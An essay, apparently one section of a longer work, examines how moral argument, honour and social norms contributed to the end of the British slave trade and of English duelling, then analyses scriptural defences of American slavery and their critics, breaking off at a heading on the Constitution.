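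Arguments between Britain and the American colonists over who was to blame for slavery changed how people saw it. Most had treated slavery as part of how the world worked, and therefore as nobody's fault. If one side deserved blame, then slavery was something people had chosen, and anyone who opposed it could claim some credit. Christopher Leslie Brown calls this credit moral capital. After losing the American war, part of the British elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire. Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the movement drew its power from a yearning for moral worth after that defeat. Opposing slavery, which had once seemed eccentric, became a mark of virtue. Brown claims only that the American Revolution created the conditions for the campaign, not that it caused it.

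Particular people still had to start the campaign, and most of them had other aims as well. James Ramsay, a doctor and clergyman who had himself owned slaves, spent about two decades in the Caribbean urging planters to treat enslaved people better, and turned against the planters when they ignored him. He took his complaints to a group of Anglican evangelicals who met at Barham Court in Kent, including the writer Hannah More and the politician William Wilberforce. As Brown explains in *Moral Capital*, an interview for the Revolution 250 Podcast, they wanted to convert enslaved Africans and correctly thought that slaveholders were obstructing this. They also hoped that a popular moral cause would bring religion back into public life. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important of the English campaigners, was in his twenties and saw the cause as his chance to make a name for himself.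 Brown doesn't think these other motives made the campaigners insincere.

On this account, a consistency argument did matter, but it seems to have had its largest effect in Britain, among the accusers rather than the accused, which is not how philosophers usually imagine such arguments working. The British writers who accused the colonists of hypocrisy did not want abolition, and most of the slaveholders they accused kept their slaves. But people in Britain who had used slavery to prove their moral superiority now had to explain their own slave trade. The idea of natural rights was centuries old, but it was new for a political opponent to have something to gain by pointing out the contradiction.

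Some of the evidence for this is thin. Brown himself says that the soul-searching after the war is very hard to document. In *How Ideology Works*, a review of the historical debate, Palmer (2009) asks whether the main writers Brown cites influenced anyone. Malachy Postlethwayt, an insider at the failing Royal African Company, wanted Africans to grow sugar and cotton in Africa, which would make the Atlantic trade unnecessary. Maurice Morgann wanted to free slaves and use them to colonise hot countries for Britain. Their writings show that someone could oppose slavery for the sake of the empire, but not that the petitioners of 1788 had heard of these proposals.

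The British campaign's popularity is also poor evidence that its supporters would have given up much to end slavery. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for slavery or against it. Hardly anyone there owned slaves, so signing a petition was easy and made the signer look good. The hundreds of thousands of signatures are still good evidence that Britons disapproved of slavery.

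### Would it have happened anyway?

The philosopher William MacAskill relies on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) when he suggests that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. He calls an outcome contingent to the extent that it would not have happened anyway, or not for a long time (Plant 2023, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*). According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

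Brown's main reason is that the campaign had no precedent. Earlier critics attacked particular kinds of slavery. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans, and Muslim revivalists in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders. Neither held that slavery was wrong everywhere. Brown adds that the British campaign began when the slave trade was at its height, and that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. (Economic historians still argue about how profitable it was, which a later section discusses.) He also believes that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force.

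The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks because it treats every earlier society as a fair test of whether a campaign would arise. Perhaps a mass campaign requires newspapers, a reliable post and a legislature that responds to petitions. Eighteenth-century Britain had good roads, probably the best postal service in the world, little censorship and, from 1771, newspapers with the right to print parliamentary speeches. Ancient Rome had only the roads. If these were the necessary conditions, a campaign appeared within a few decades of the first time they were all present, which is roughly what a believer in inevitability would predict.

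Britain's success also makes it impossible to know whether the French or the Dutch would have started a lasting campaign by themselves, because the Royal Navy and British diplomats went on to press other countries to give up the slave trade. There were some early moves against slavery elsewhere. Portugal declared in 1761 that slaves who landed there would be free, apparently with little or no popular movement behind the decision, but it kept slavery in its colonies. Vermont's constitution banned slavery in 1777, during the same revolution that Brown thinks made the British campaign possible.

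Brown concedes that the question "can't be proved or disproved," and he has worded his own answer differently at different times. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely. In the other interview he declined to call the present worldwide consensus against slavery unlikely or highly contingent, and said only that it was not a natural result of modernisation. He is most confident about the start of the campaign. He finds it surprising that one began at all, and thinks that once it existed, each generation would fight over slavery again until some kind of legislation became far more likely. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

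Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* also disputes which people and events the question should cover, complaining that MacAskill credits moral entrepreneurs such as Lay and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. Including these events adds more things that might have gone differently and doesn't make abolition any more inevitable. Brown makes a good case that the campaign need not have started in the 1780s or taken the form it did, but we cannot tell from one success whether slavery would otherwise be legal today.

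### Testimony, a diagram and the novel

Clarkson spent much of 1787 in the slaving ports of Bristol and Liverpool, where he questioned sailors, collected shackles and thumbscrews, and copied ships' crew lists. Defenders of the trade said it trained sailors for the navy, but Clarkson could now use the lists to show that it killed British sailors at an alarming rate. However, this argument was about British lives and naval strength, and someone could accept it without caring at all about Africans.

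Much of what Clarkson gathered about the captives was more vivid than new. The best-known example is a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which the Plymouth abolitionists first printed at the end of 1788. It shows 454 people laid out in rows below deck. Clarkson wrote that it "seemed to make an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it." He was not a neutral witness, but the print's wide circulation suggests that other campaigners agreed. Brown thinks the attack on the trade worked by making visible what everybody knew and preferred not to think about. If so, the *Brookes* is more an example of expanded sympathy than of new facts.

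In his *Interesting Narrative* (1789), Olaudah Equiano told British readers about his capture in Africa, his years in slavery and his conversion to Christianity, in religious language that many of them shared. Brown regards the book as crucial to the early movement. Equiano had already been an activist for years, and had alerted Sharp to the case of the *Zong*, a ship whose captain had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard so that the owners could claim insurance. The London committee and the first wave of petitions came before both the book and the diagram, so neither can have started the campaign, though both may well have helped it grow.

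Equiano's life also shows that suffering under slavery could do little to turn someone against it as an institution. After buying his freedom, he worked for a time in the slave business. Brown mentions princes from what is now Nigeria whom traders seized and shipped to the Americas by mistake. They objected to their own enslavement because they were princes, and when they got home they went back to selling slaves.

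The British evidence fits poorly with Kumar and Campbell's theory that Britons turned against slavery when they learned that Africans were not inferior. Brown says nearly everyone on the European side, including abolitionists, kept believing in racial inferiority in some form. If he is right, many people joined the campaign without first giving up the false belief that had supposedly kept them from opposing slavery.

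Some white Britons may have sympathised with enslaved people because they feared something similar. Press gangs seized more than 80,000 men for the navy during the American war, and people rioted in at least 22 ports. Anthis and Anthis suggest that working men who risked kidnapping, flogging and death from foreign diseases could imagine what slavery was like. This guess is plausible, but the navy had been taking men this way since the 1600s, so only the scale of the wartime seizures could help explain why the campaign began when it did.

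The historian Lynn Hunt looks to fiction instead, arguing in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that novels told in letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761), trained readers to share the feelings of people unlike themselves. A gentleman who had wept over the servant girl's letters in *Pamela* found it harder to deny that servants had an inner life like his own. Hunt thinks this sympathy helped make equal rights seem self-evident and contributed to the turn against judicial torture.

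The timing only partly supports Hunt's account. The British slave trade grew enormously in the decades when *Pamela* and its imitators were selling. The heroines were also white Europeans, and a reader could learn to pity a maid in Bedfordshire without pitying slaves in Jamaica. Samuel Moyn, another historian of rights, objects in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that the rights of man in the eighteenth century were mainly the rights of citizens within a state, not yet the universal claims that Hunt wants to explain. Brown accepts that people were becoming more squeamish about bloody punishments, but he asks whether antislavery resulted from this new sensibility or helped produce it. Opposition to flogging in the navy, for example, came partly from opposition to whipping slaves.

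### An appeal to British honour

If many Britons already disapproved of slavery, the campaign must have done something other than convince them that it was wrong. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Tam says that the campaign changed what Britons believed they owed one another as Britons. She takes a social norm to be a principle that the members of a group have jointly committed to. It binds only those members, because they expect one another to comply, as with wearing black to a funeral. Such a norm can outweigh a person's moral beliefs. Tam argues that before the 1770s an honourable Briton was supposed to defend property, trade and national prosperity, which made it hard to object to the slave trade in public.

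The abolitionists answered with what Tam calls "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group appeal to other members about what the group stands for. The Quakers on the London committee played down their religion and wrote as Britons to Britons. Sharp called slavery a "national sin," and More's poem *Slavery* (1788) treated it as an insult to the empire that her readers loved. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom, which the planters understood as freedom to trade and keep one's property, and the abolitionists as freedom from another person's arbitrary power. Tam thinks Mansfield's judgment helped to settle this dispute, because the public took it to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law.

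Most of this is internal critique. The abolitionists argued that the slave trade violated a value its defenders loudly professed. Tam adds that this value had force because people wanted to remain Britons in good standing, which brings her close to the explanation from honour. On her account, the petitions could also influence readers without offering a new argument against the trade, because each reader could see from a long list of names that other Britons now expected them to oppose it.

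Part of her story doesn't fit the definition, however. Tam says that humanitarian concern was not originally part of the code of national honour and that the abolitionists added it. This changed the standard, and a defender of slavery who cared only about prosperity and property could fairly have answered that he had never accepted the new one. Even the shared value of freedom did not decide the case by itself, since each side interpreted it differently. If Mansfield's authority was decisive, that was partly because people misunderstood what he had ruled.

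"We"-reasoning also restricts who can make the argument. Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave living in London, wrote as an African in his 1787 book, which attacked slavery itself and not just the trade. On Tam's theory, he had the moral right to object but no standing to tell Britons what British honour required. She admits that this is a serious limit, because if all of a group's members are ignorant or afraid, nobody can begin the process.

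Tam's claim that the British public already knew slavery was evil is the weakest part of her argument. She quotes Robert Bisset as evidence of the old code. He wrote in 1805 that the whole nation had once agreed on using slaves and that no friend of English liberty "ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery." Bisset was exaggerating, but people who never question the justice of a practice are not hiding knowledge that it is unjust. The private remarks that Sharp recorded support Tam better, though they come from a few dozen lords at most. She also doubts that John Newton, the slave-ship captain, changed his mind only when abolitionists challenged the trade. Some historians think he had changed it earlier and kept quiet until 1788, but his silence would look the same if he had seen nothing wrong with the trade until then.

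Tam does not explain why the appeal to honour succeeded in the late 1780s in particular. Brown's account can explain the timing, because the loss of America had just made Britain's moral standing a matter of debate. The two accounts complement each other, but both depend heavily on the words of leading campaigners, and Tam accepts that the leaders may have reasoned morally while most of their followers acted from patriotism.

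### Timing, motives and relative weight

Narrative history is best at establishing the order of events. It shows that the moral arguments came long before the campaign, and that the campaign came before the *Brookes* print and Equiano's book. It can also uncover some of the leaders' private motives, such as Clarkson's ambition or the evangelicals' hopes for religion, but not the motives of the hundreds of thousands who only signed petitions.

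Narrative history is much less useful for deciding how much each cause contributed, as the events just before emancipation show. The Whigs came to power in late 1830 with little interest in slavery. Around Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica rose in a revolt that, in Taylor's account, left ministers afraid of losing the Caribbean to civil war. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the small corrupt constituencies that had sent the planters' allies to Parliament. At the election that followed, the Agency Committee collected its pledges, and the new House of Commons was the first with a majority for ending slavery. Taylor can put these events in order and show how each one helped. But they all happened in one country within about three years, and there is no comparable case in which the revolt did not happen or the old constituencies survived, so he cannot measure how much difference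 each one made.

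## The end of duelling in England

The campaign against slavery had to overcome planters, merchants and their allies in Parliament, but hardly anyone made a living from duelling. Economic interests are therefore less likely to hide the effects of moral argument and honour in the case of duelling. The custom reached England from Italy in the sixteenth century, and gentlemen kept it up for nearly three hundred years.

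### Why a gentleman fought

A duel began when one gentleman felt that another had insulted him. If he could not get an apology, he sent a challenge, and each man chose a friend as his second. The seconds tried to settle the quarrel, and if they failed, they agreed on the ground, the distance and the signal to fire. Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, traces how these rules developed in London. By the late eighteenth century pistols had replaced swords, and the men typically met early in the morning on a heath or common and stood about ten paces apart. Taking careful aim was bad form. In 72 of the 78 pistol duels whose records give the number of shots, each man fired only once or twice. The seconds could then declare that honour was satisfied.

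Enlightenment critics pointed out that the result of a duel had nothing to do with who was in the wrong. A liar could shoot the man who had accused him of lying. Standing still under fire proved only that a man had courage, but by this period most duellists mainly wanted to prove their courage.

A man who refused a challenge could lose the company of his equals. Officers sent a colleague who refused "to Coventry", meaning they would not speak to him except on duty. *Killing with Courtesy* (Banks, 2008) mentions a Captain Bulkley, who in 1785 asked for a court of inquiry into another captain's offensive behaviour. His fellow officers shunned him until he fought the man. Civilians were under pressure too. The politician Charles James Fox assured William Adam that he had meant no insult in a Commons speech, and Adam at first accepted this. Adam then said his friends were not satisfied and demanded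 a published letter. Fox refused, and the two men fought. A gentleman could think duelling wrong and still believe, as Alexander Hamilton did, that he had to accept a challenge.

### Appiah's argument

The case against duelling was older than the modern duel. The church had condemned trial by combat as early as the ninth century. Protestants were just as hostile, and William Wilberforce wrote in 1797 that a duellist deliberately preferred "the favour of man" to the favour of God. At common law, killing someone in a duel was murder. *The Contest in the Courtroom* (Banks, 2023) explains that an act of 1803 made it a capital offence even to shoot at a person and miss, but that nobody used it against duellists. Men who killed according to the rules could expect a pardon or a token punishment for manslaughter.

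Critics also appealed to honour itself. From Francis Bacon onwards, they argued that true honour came from virtue, and that the duellist's honour was false because it depended on fashion and the fear of shame. Some Enlightenment writers added that refusing a challenge took more courage than accepting one. This internal critique, too, was nearly two centuries old by 1800.

Appiah bases his thesis on this history. He argues that the objections to duelling were old and that the practice continued in spite of them. Duelling even became more common around 1800, when officers fighting the French brought home the army's ideas of honour. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Appiah argues, the code of honour itself changed, and a gentleman who fought a duel began to attract the contempt that duelling had once protected him from. Duelling then died out, and Appiah concludes that the change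 in the code ended it. In an interview with Big Think he is more cautious and calls the shift in honour "one of the things" that ended duelling.

### Wellington and Winchilsea

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, was trying to pass a law to let Catholics sit in Parliament. The Earl of Winchilsea, a fierce Protestant, wrote to a newspaper accusing him of "insidious designs" against English liberties and of supporting the new Anglican college insincerely, according to King's College London's *Winchilsea insults Wellington*. Wellington demanded an apology, and Winchilsea refused. They fought a duel at eight in the morning on 21 March, and King's College London's *The Duel* records that Wellington's second was a member of his own government. Wellington fired first and missed, perhaps on purpose, and Winchilsea then fired into the air. Winchilsea then apologised, since he could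 now do so without being called a coward.

If Wellington had killed Winchilsea, the House of Lords would have tried him, and he would at least have had to resign. Many people thought his honour had not required him to take that risk. The diarist Charles Greville, in an entry reprinted in Prospect's *A satirical view of Wellington's duel*, called Winchilsea a "maniac" and wrote that everybody had expected the duke to treat him with "silent contempt." Cartoonists mocked the duel. The Morning Post called it "too monstrous" that Wellington should risk his life for a "social superstition." Yet, according to *Wellington–Winchilsea duel*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the duel improved Wellington's reputation and stopped slanders that were weakening his government.

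This partly supports Appiah, because Greville and the cartoonists were already applying the newer code. But a prime minister was still rewarded for following the old one. The duel is unusually well documented, as Dolphin notes in *Gentlemanly Satisfaction*, but one quarrel between two peers can't show how common either attitude was.

### Why the code changed

Appiah's explanation is incomplete unless he can say why the demands of honour changed. Following the historian V. G. Kiernan, he points to the businessmen and officials who were displacing the aristocracy and disliked its privileges. Donna Andrew had similarly argued that commerce produced a new class confident enough to replace the old idea of a gentleman with its own (quoted in Banks 2023, *The Reformation of Space, Place and Mind*).

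Appiah also offers a nearly opposite explanation, that the upper classes gave up duelling because their social inferiors had taken it up. Bacon predicted in 1614 that men of birth would abandon it once it came down to "barbers surgeons and butchers". In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that this had happened when some linen drapers' assistants began fighting duels on Sunday mornings. Banks rejects this hypothesis, which he associates with the historian Antony Simpson. Shoemaker also found few middle-class duellists in London, although his study stops in 1800, before the years Cobden was probably remembering. Cobden's anecdote may also be unreliable, because the duelling tailor was a stock comic figure. *Killing with Courtesy* notes that The Times printed the same story about two tailors in Hyde Park in both 1786 and 1791.

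Andrew's explanation also has a gap. Banks searched provincial newspapers at intervals between 1800 and 1840, and the nearest duel to Manchester he found was between two militia officers in Liverpool. The index to a Hull newspaper lists no duels from 1794 to 1825. People in commercial towns may well have disapproved of duelling, but there was hardly any duelling there to end. Most of the people who had to change were officers and landed gentlemen, and it isn't obvious why they should have cared what people in Manchester thought.

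Shoemaker thinks the important changes came earlier and from within polite society. In the sword duels he sampled, more than a fifth of the participants died. The switch to pistols cut the death rate by about two-thirds. Pistols were becoming more accurate, but fewer duellists died because the rules discouraged aiming and the seconds stepped in early. He attributes these rules to a growing dislike of bloodshed and to new standards of politeness, under which a gentleman was supposed to control his anger and consider others' feelings. Duels also drew fewer spectators as they moved from the squares of central London to its outskirts, partly because ordinary people kept trying to stop them.

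If Shoemaker is right, the duel lost much of its support well before the class changes that Appiah emphasises. But he also says that making duels safer may have helped the practice last. A man who disliked killing could accept a challenge more easily if he expected both men to survive.

The figures behind these accounts are rough. King's College London's *Duelling History* gives 172 recorded duels and 69 deaths for George III's reign (1760–1820). Andrew's *Scandal, the Law and the Press* reports 311 known duels in the 1780s alone. Fatal duels were much more likely to be recorded than those in which no one was hurt, so any death rate from such sources is probably too high.

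In that later work, Andrew adds the courts and the newspapers to her explanation. She found only four press reports from the 1750s and 1760s of men who took a challenger to court instead of fighting, but 28 from the 1780s and 62 from the 1790s. In 1800 Lord George Cavendish refused to fight a former militia captain, who then insulted him at the opera and publicly called him a coward. Cavendish sued, and a letter in The Times thanked him for it. When General Coote took a challenger to court, George III had a letter praising Coote read aloud in every military camp in the country. Newspaper readers could see that men of undoubted courage were refusing to duel. In the London papers Andrew checked for 1800, fourteen duels went ahead, while magistrates or courts dealt with eight other quarrels. In 1830, five duels went ahead, and magistrates or courts dealt with ten other quarrels.

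Banks doubts that harsher treatment of men who killed in duels caused duelling to decline. Andrew's argument is compatible with that doubt, because her cases are about challenges, and judges could offer gentlemen a respectable way to refuse a challenge without hanging anyone. However, her three sample years are weak evidence of a trend. Gentlemen may also have gone to court because opinion had already changed, in which case the lawsuits were a result of the new code as well as a cause of it.

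### The army rules of 1844

Officers had the most to lose by refusing a challenge. In more than half of the duels Andrew counted for the 1780s, at least one duellist was in the armed forces. In September 1843 Wellington, who had fought Winchilsea fourteen years earlier, sent Prince Albert a letter for Queen Victoria and his own plan, both about duelling in the army. The covering note survives as *Letter from the Duke of Wellington to Prince Albert*. The next year the government revised the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, to describe making and accepting apologies as suitable conduct for honourable men. The government also refused pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels.

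The pension rule let an officer refuse a duel without sounding like a coward, because he could say he had to think of his wife. Simpson, whom Shoemaker quotes, was struck by how quickly men of all classes took the chance to give up duelling. He infers that their earlier acceptance had concealed an "unacted-upon distaste" for it. The libel law and the attitude of judges were changing at about the same time, so the end of duelling can't be credited to the army's rules alone.

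The evidence also suggests that duelling did not end cleanly in 1844. Masterson, in *Cut…paste…fire! Victorian journalism, duelling and the fabrication of history*, argues that newspapers declared duelling extinct while they were still reporting challenges. After a prominent case, journalists would write a short history of duelling that ended with that case, and later journalists copied it without checking what had happened since. In 1852 the two members of Parliament for Canterbury fought a duel over an election, and The Times made fun of them. As late as 1862 the army court-martialled and acquitted Captain Arthur Robertson, whose fellow officers had tried to drive him out of the regiment for failing to challenge a man who insulted him at his club.

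Robertson's case fits poorly with Appiah's argument. Duels had almost stopped by then, yet some officers still thought it shameful not to issue a challenge, so in at least one regiment behaviour had changed before the honour code did.

### Whether the old arguments had a delayed effect

Appiah's first two premises show that the arguments against duelling were not enough to end it, but the arguments may still have contributed. A man may know for twenty years that smoking is bad for him and quit only when his workmates do, yet he might have kept smoking even then if he had thought cigarettes were harmless. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books raises this objection to Appiah, saying that the traditional arguments gained "new pragmatic force" once social class and public opinion had changed. On this reading, many gentlemen already accepted the arguments but did not act on them because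 of the penalty for refusing a challenge.

Critics had been calling the duellist's honour false since Bacon's time, so if an argument's age showed that it had no effect, this would count against appeals to honour too. By the 1840s, many more of the people whose respect a gentleman needed agreed with these critics.

Appiah concedes part of this, saying the moral arguments "were not irrelevant," because honour requires a standard by which people judge one another, and that standard is sometimes moral. In her review *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, Krause (2011) thinks honour combines a wish for respect with a code that a person believes in, and complains that Appiah often writes as if only reputation mattered. A gentleman who stopped duelling just to avoid being laughed at was protecting his reputation, but if he also agreed with the people laughing, the old arguments may have helped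 to persuade him.

What people found contemptible about duels helps to tell the two readings apart. The Morning Post's phrase "social superstition" is a version of the old complaint that duelling was irrational, so in that case the argument was part of the ridicule. In Cobden's account, the upper classes despised duels because shop assistants were fighting them, a snobbery that had nothing to do with the moral case. It would also help to know whether gentlemen dropped harmless customs just as fast when shop assistants copied them. If they did, the moral objections to duelling probably added little.

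Historians could also look at whether the first men to refuse had objected to duelling in private for years, as they should have if the arguments had a delayed effect. The writer George Buchan reported in 1823 that more officers were declining challenges every year and living "under impressions little known a few years ago," which suggests that they refused out of conviction. Lord George Cavendish fits this pattern less well, since he had acted as a second in a duel only five years before he went to court. Comparing England with other countries is less useful. Frenchmen, Germans and Italians had the same arguments and went on duelling into the twentieth century, but both readings predict this wherever refusal still brought disgrace.

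The rapid change after 1844 is the best evidence for a delayed effect, because it suggests that many men had been waiting for an excuse to stop. But Simpson's "distaste" is ambiguous. An officer might have welcomed the change because he thought duelling was wrong, or because he did not want to be shot. Only letters or diaries written before the rules changed could show which it was.

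## The texts of the debate: scripture and the Constitution used to defend American slavery

Patrick Henry wrote in 1773 that he could not justify owning slaves, but by the 1840s many white Southerners believed that they could. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie 2015) describes how the old view of slavery as a tolerable evil broke down, as some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully and others defended it in ever more idealistic terms. In the United States both sides appealed mainly to the Bible and the Constitution. A consistency argument should have a good chance of success between people who share so many premises, but slavery's defenders argued from those premises too.

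### The passages that defenders cited

In *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841), Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Virginia, starts from the rule that nothing is a sin unless the Bible shows it to be one, by a prohibition, a moral principle or the example of inspired men. Many of his Northern critics also accepted this rule. Under it, anyone who calls slavery a sin has to find the place in scripture that condemns it.

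Stringfellow found only passages that seemed to approve of slavery. In Genesis 9, Noah curses his grandson Canaan to be "a servant of servants." Stringfellow took Africans to be Canaan's descendants and inferred that God had decreed slavery before it existed. Abraham, whom God honoured above other men, had 318 slaves born in his household whom he could arm for battle. When his slave Hagar fled from harsh treatment, an angel told her to go back and submit. Leviticus 25 was the most useful passage because it needed almost no interpretation. In it, God permits the Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their children as property for ever.

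In the New Testament, Ephesians 6 tells servants to obey their masters "with fear and trembling" and tells masters to stop threatening them. Slavery existed in every province of the Roman Empire, so Stringfellow thought it very strange that Jesus would not forbid it if he wanted it to end. Some abolitionists replied that these "servants" were not slaves. Joseph R. Wilson answered in *Rev. Joseph R. Wilson on the Bible and Slavery* that the Greek word *doulos* meant a slave, both in the New Testament and in the classical authors.

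Both sides claimed Paul's letter to Philemon. In it, Paul sends Onesimus, usually thought to be a runaway slave, back to his master. Defenders of slavery saw a precedent for returning fugitives. Opponents pointed out that Paul asks Philemon to receive Onesimus as more than a servant, "a brother beloved." But in 1 Timothy 6, Paul tells slaves not to despise Christian masters "because they are brethren," and to serve them more willingly. Stringfellow relied heavily on this verse because it seemed to show that two men could be brothers in the church while one of them owned the other.

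The curse on Canaan was the weakest of these arguments. As early as 1808, the antislavery writer David Barrow denied that Africans descended from Canaan. Opderbeck, in *James Henley Thornwell on "The Rights and Duties of Masters"*, notes that even Robert Dabney, a fierce defender of Virginia, thought the scientific evidence for this ancestry was lacking. But defenders of slavery could give up the curse without weakening their case much, because their arguments from Leviticus and Ephesians did not depend on it.

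### Thornwell's concessions

James Henley Thornwell, a leading Presbyterian theologian in South Carolina, preached his best-known sermon on slavery in Charleston in May 1850, at the dedication of a church for enslaved people. *The Rights and the Duties of Masters* never mentions the curse, and it concedes a surprising amount to the abolitionists. Thornwell insisted that black people were "of one blood" with whites, against scientists who claimed that the races had separate origins. He also granted that nobody can own another person's soul or conscience, that enslaving a free person was a crime, and that there would be no slavery in a perfect world.

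None of this led Thornwell to conclude that slaveholders should free their slaves. He saw slavery, like poverty and disease, as a result of human sin, and thought Christians had to do their duty in a fallen world without expecting to abolish all its wrongs. He held that a relationship that began in wrongdoing could still create real duties, as a father has duties to a child born outside marriage. He also redefined slavery as an obligation to work for someone else without having agreed to a contract, which gave the master a right to the slave's labour but not to the slave. If that was all slavery was, abolitionists were wrong to say that it turned people into things.

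Stringfellow had defined slavery differently, as holding a person without consent "as property; to be bought, sold, and transferred." He thought the Bible approved of exactly this, an arrangement Thornwell dismissed as a fiction. The law matched Stringfellow's definition, since South Carolina classed slaves as "chattels personal," a form of movable property. Opderbeck calls Thornwell's description of the legal system wildly inaccurate.

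A critic could therefore have used Thornwell's own standard against the slavery that existed around him, and to some extent Thornwell did so himself. He said the state had a duty to protect slaves' rights by law, and he acknowledged that Southern law denied slaves the right to acquire knowledge. But he treated such failings as defects in particular laws, which legislators could correct without ending slavery. Internal critique could lead him to ask for better-regulated slavery, and he had an answer for anyone who wanted more.

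### From the letter to the spirit

Many abolitionists responded that even if certain verses permitted slavery, the Bible as a whole taught justice, mercy and the unity of mankind. *Battle for the Bible* (Noll, 2006) recounts a debate in Cincinnati in 1845 that lasted eight hours a day for four days. Jonathan Blanchard argued for abolition. His opponent, Nathan Rice, hoped that slavery would eventually end by consent but denied that the Bible called it evil in itself. Rice out-argued Blanchard on particular verses, and Blanchard kept returning to "the general principles of the Bible," which he connected with the Declaration of Independence.

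Noll, a historian of American religion, explains why the literal reading was so hard to defeat. Any literate Protestant could open Leviticus 25 and decide what it meant without help from a bishop or a professor. Someone who argued that the passage did not really sanction slavery was asking readers to trust an expert over the text, and readers who looked at the expert's other beliefs would usually find something unorthodox. American churches had grown enormously while teaching people to read the Bible this way, so many believers who disliked slavery thought it dangerous to give it up.

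Leonard Bacon, a Congregationalist minister in Connecticut, wanted to oppose slavery as a sin, but he could not deny that the apostles had admitted slaveholders to their churches. He wrote in 1846 that the only ways of explaining this away were methods "which will get rid of everything." Opponents of slavery who appealed to the spirit of the Bible were making an internal critique, because they asked Christians to act on values they already held. But this method seemed to threaten the authority of the book from which Christians had learned those values.

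Other ministers and scholars tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the Bible permitted some kinds of slavery but not the American kind. The Baptist educator Francis Wayland observed that the law of Moses freed a slave whose master knocked out one of his teeth, and protected slaves who escaped to a Hebrew town. Anyone who justified slavery by this law also had to accept its restrictions. James Pendleton, a Baptist preacher in Kentucky, made a similar point about Abraham's armed men, whom Stringfellow had cited as evidence that Abraham owned many slaves. Southern states usually banned slaves from having weapons, so Pendleton doubted that these men were slaves in the American sense.

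The biblical scholar Tayler Lewis gave perhaps the best argument of this kind. Leviticus allowed the Israelites to enslave only "heathen," but Christians believed that Jesus had offered salvation to all nations. Lewis said that in the religious sense there were no longer any heathen for God's people to enslave. He also asked why masters who took the Bible so seriously did not free slaves who became Christians. Enslaved Christians made up the congregation of Thornwell's new church.

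Noll thinks these arguments failed partly because they were subtle. To follow them, a reader had to compare many passages and learn about ancient law, while the proslavery reader needed only one verse. Southerners could also easily group men like Lewis with the radicals who seemed to be attacking the Bible. And many white Americans would not accept what Lewis called "the blood unity of the race." This last reason suggests that the proslavery reading did not rest on literalism alone. Leviticus does not mention Africans, and a slaveholder who only read the text literally would have had no ground for treating black Christians differently from white ones.

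Noll judges that the biblical defence convinced most Southerners and many Northerners, but the writings of ministers cannot show how many people believed it because of the verses. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), the slaveowner St. Clare suspects that if the price of cotton collapsed, the churches would quickly discover that scripture opposed slavery. (The next section takes up statistical evidence that Southern ideology followed cotton.)

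### The Golden Rule and the proslavery reply

Abolitionists drew their shortest argument from the Golden Rule, Jesus's instruction to do to others what you would want them to do to you. A Christian slaveholder accepts this as a command from God. He also knows that if he were a slave, he would want his master to free him, so he must free his slaves.

Thornwell replied by applying the same reasoning to other cases. A judge who imagined himself in the dock would want to go free, so he could never sentence a criminal. A rich man who imagined himself poor would want a share of the money, so he would have to give it away until his neighbours were as rich as he was. Few people on either side of the debate would have accepted both conclusions. Thornwell inferred that the Golden Rule requires us to give people what it would be "right and reasonable" to expect in their place, not whatever we would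 want there. An accused man can reasonably expect a fair trial, but not an acquittal whatever he has done. In Thornwell's view, a slave can reasonably expect food, shelter, religious teaching and protection from cruelty, but not freedom, so a master who provides these things has obeyed the rule.

The first half of the reply is sound, and Immanuel Kant had made the same point about judges and criminals in 1785. The second half assumes what Thornwell needed to prove, because whether a slave can reasonably expect freedom depends on whether slavery is just. The abolitionist has a similar problem, because she needs a further premise to show that the slave can reasonably expect freedom, such as that nobody may hold an innocent person in bondage. Thornwell rejects that premise, and if he accepted it, she would no longer need the Golden Rule.

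She would do better to ask what slaveholders thought reasonable for people like themselves. In the decades after independence, North African raiders captured and enslaved American sailors. White Americans did not tell these sailors to be content with kind masters, and the government paid ransoms and eventually sent warships. The Germantown Quakers had made this kind of comparison in 1688. Benjamin Franklin revived it in 1790 with a mock speech by an Algerian official, who defends the enslavement of Christians in much the same terms a Georgia congressman had just used to defend slavery at home.

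Thornwell could answer this only by finding a relevant difference between the sailors and his slaves, and his sermon contains one. He said that free citizens of England and America could not endure bondage, but that Africans might make the most moral progress in subjection to a master. He cited no biblical text for this claim about what Africans were like. The comparison with the sailors would have shown that his case depended on race more than on the Golden Rule, though it would not have forced him to free anyone.

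Stringfellow took the Golden Rule to mean the same as "love thy neighbour as thyself," which comes from Leviticus 19. Six chapters later, God allows the same people to buy slaves. Stringfellow thought it absurd that Jesus would expect his disciples to notice a contradiction in the law of Moses "which God himself never saw." He added that if the rule abolished slavery, it would have to abolish every other inequality as well. Husbands and wives could obey it even though wives were subject to their husbands, so he saw no reason why masters and slaves could not. Many white opponents of slavery also believed in a husband's authority, which made this argument awkward for them to answer. A critic who rejected both kinds of subordination could answer it easily, but only by rejecting the authority of husbands, which most readers accepted.

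### What the Constitution allowed

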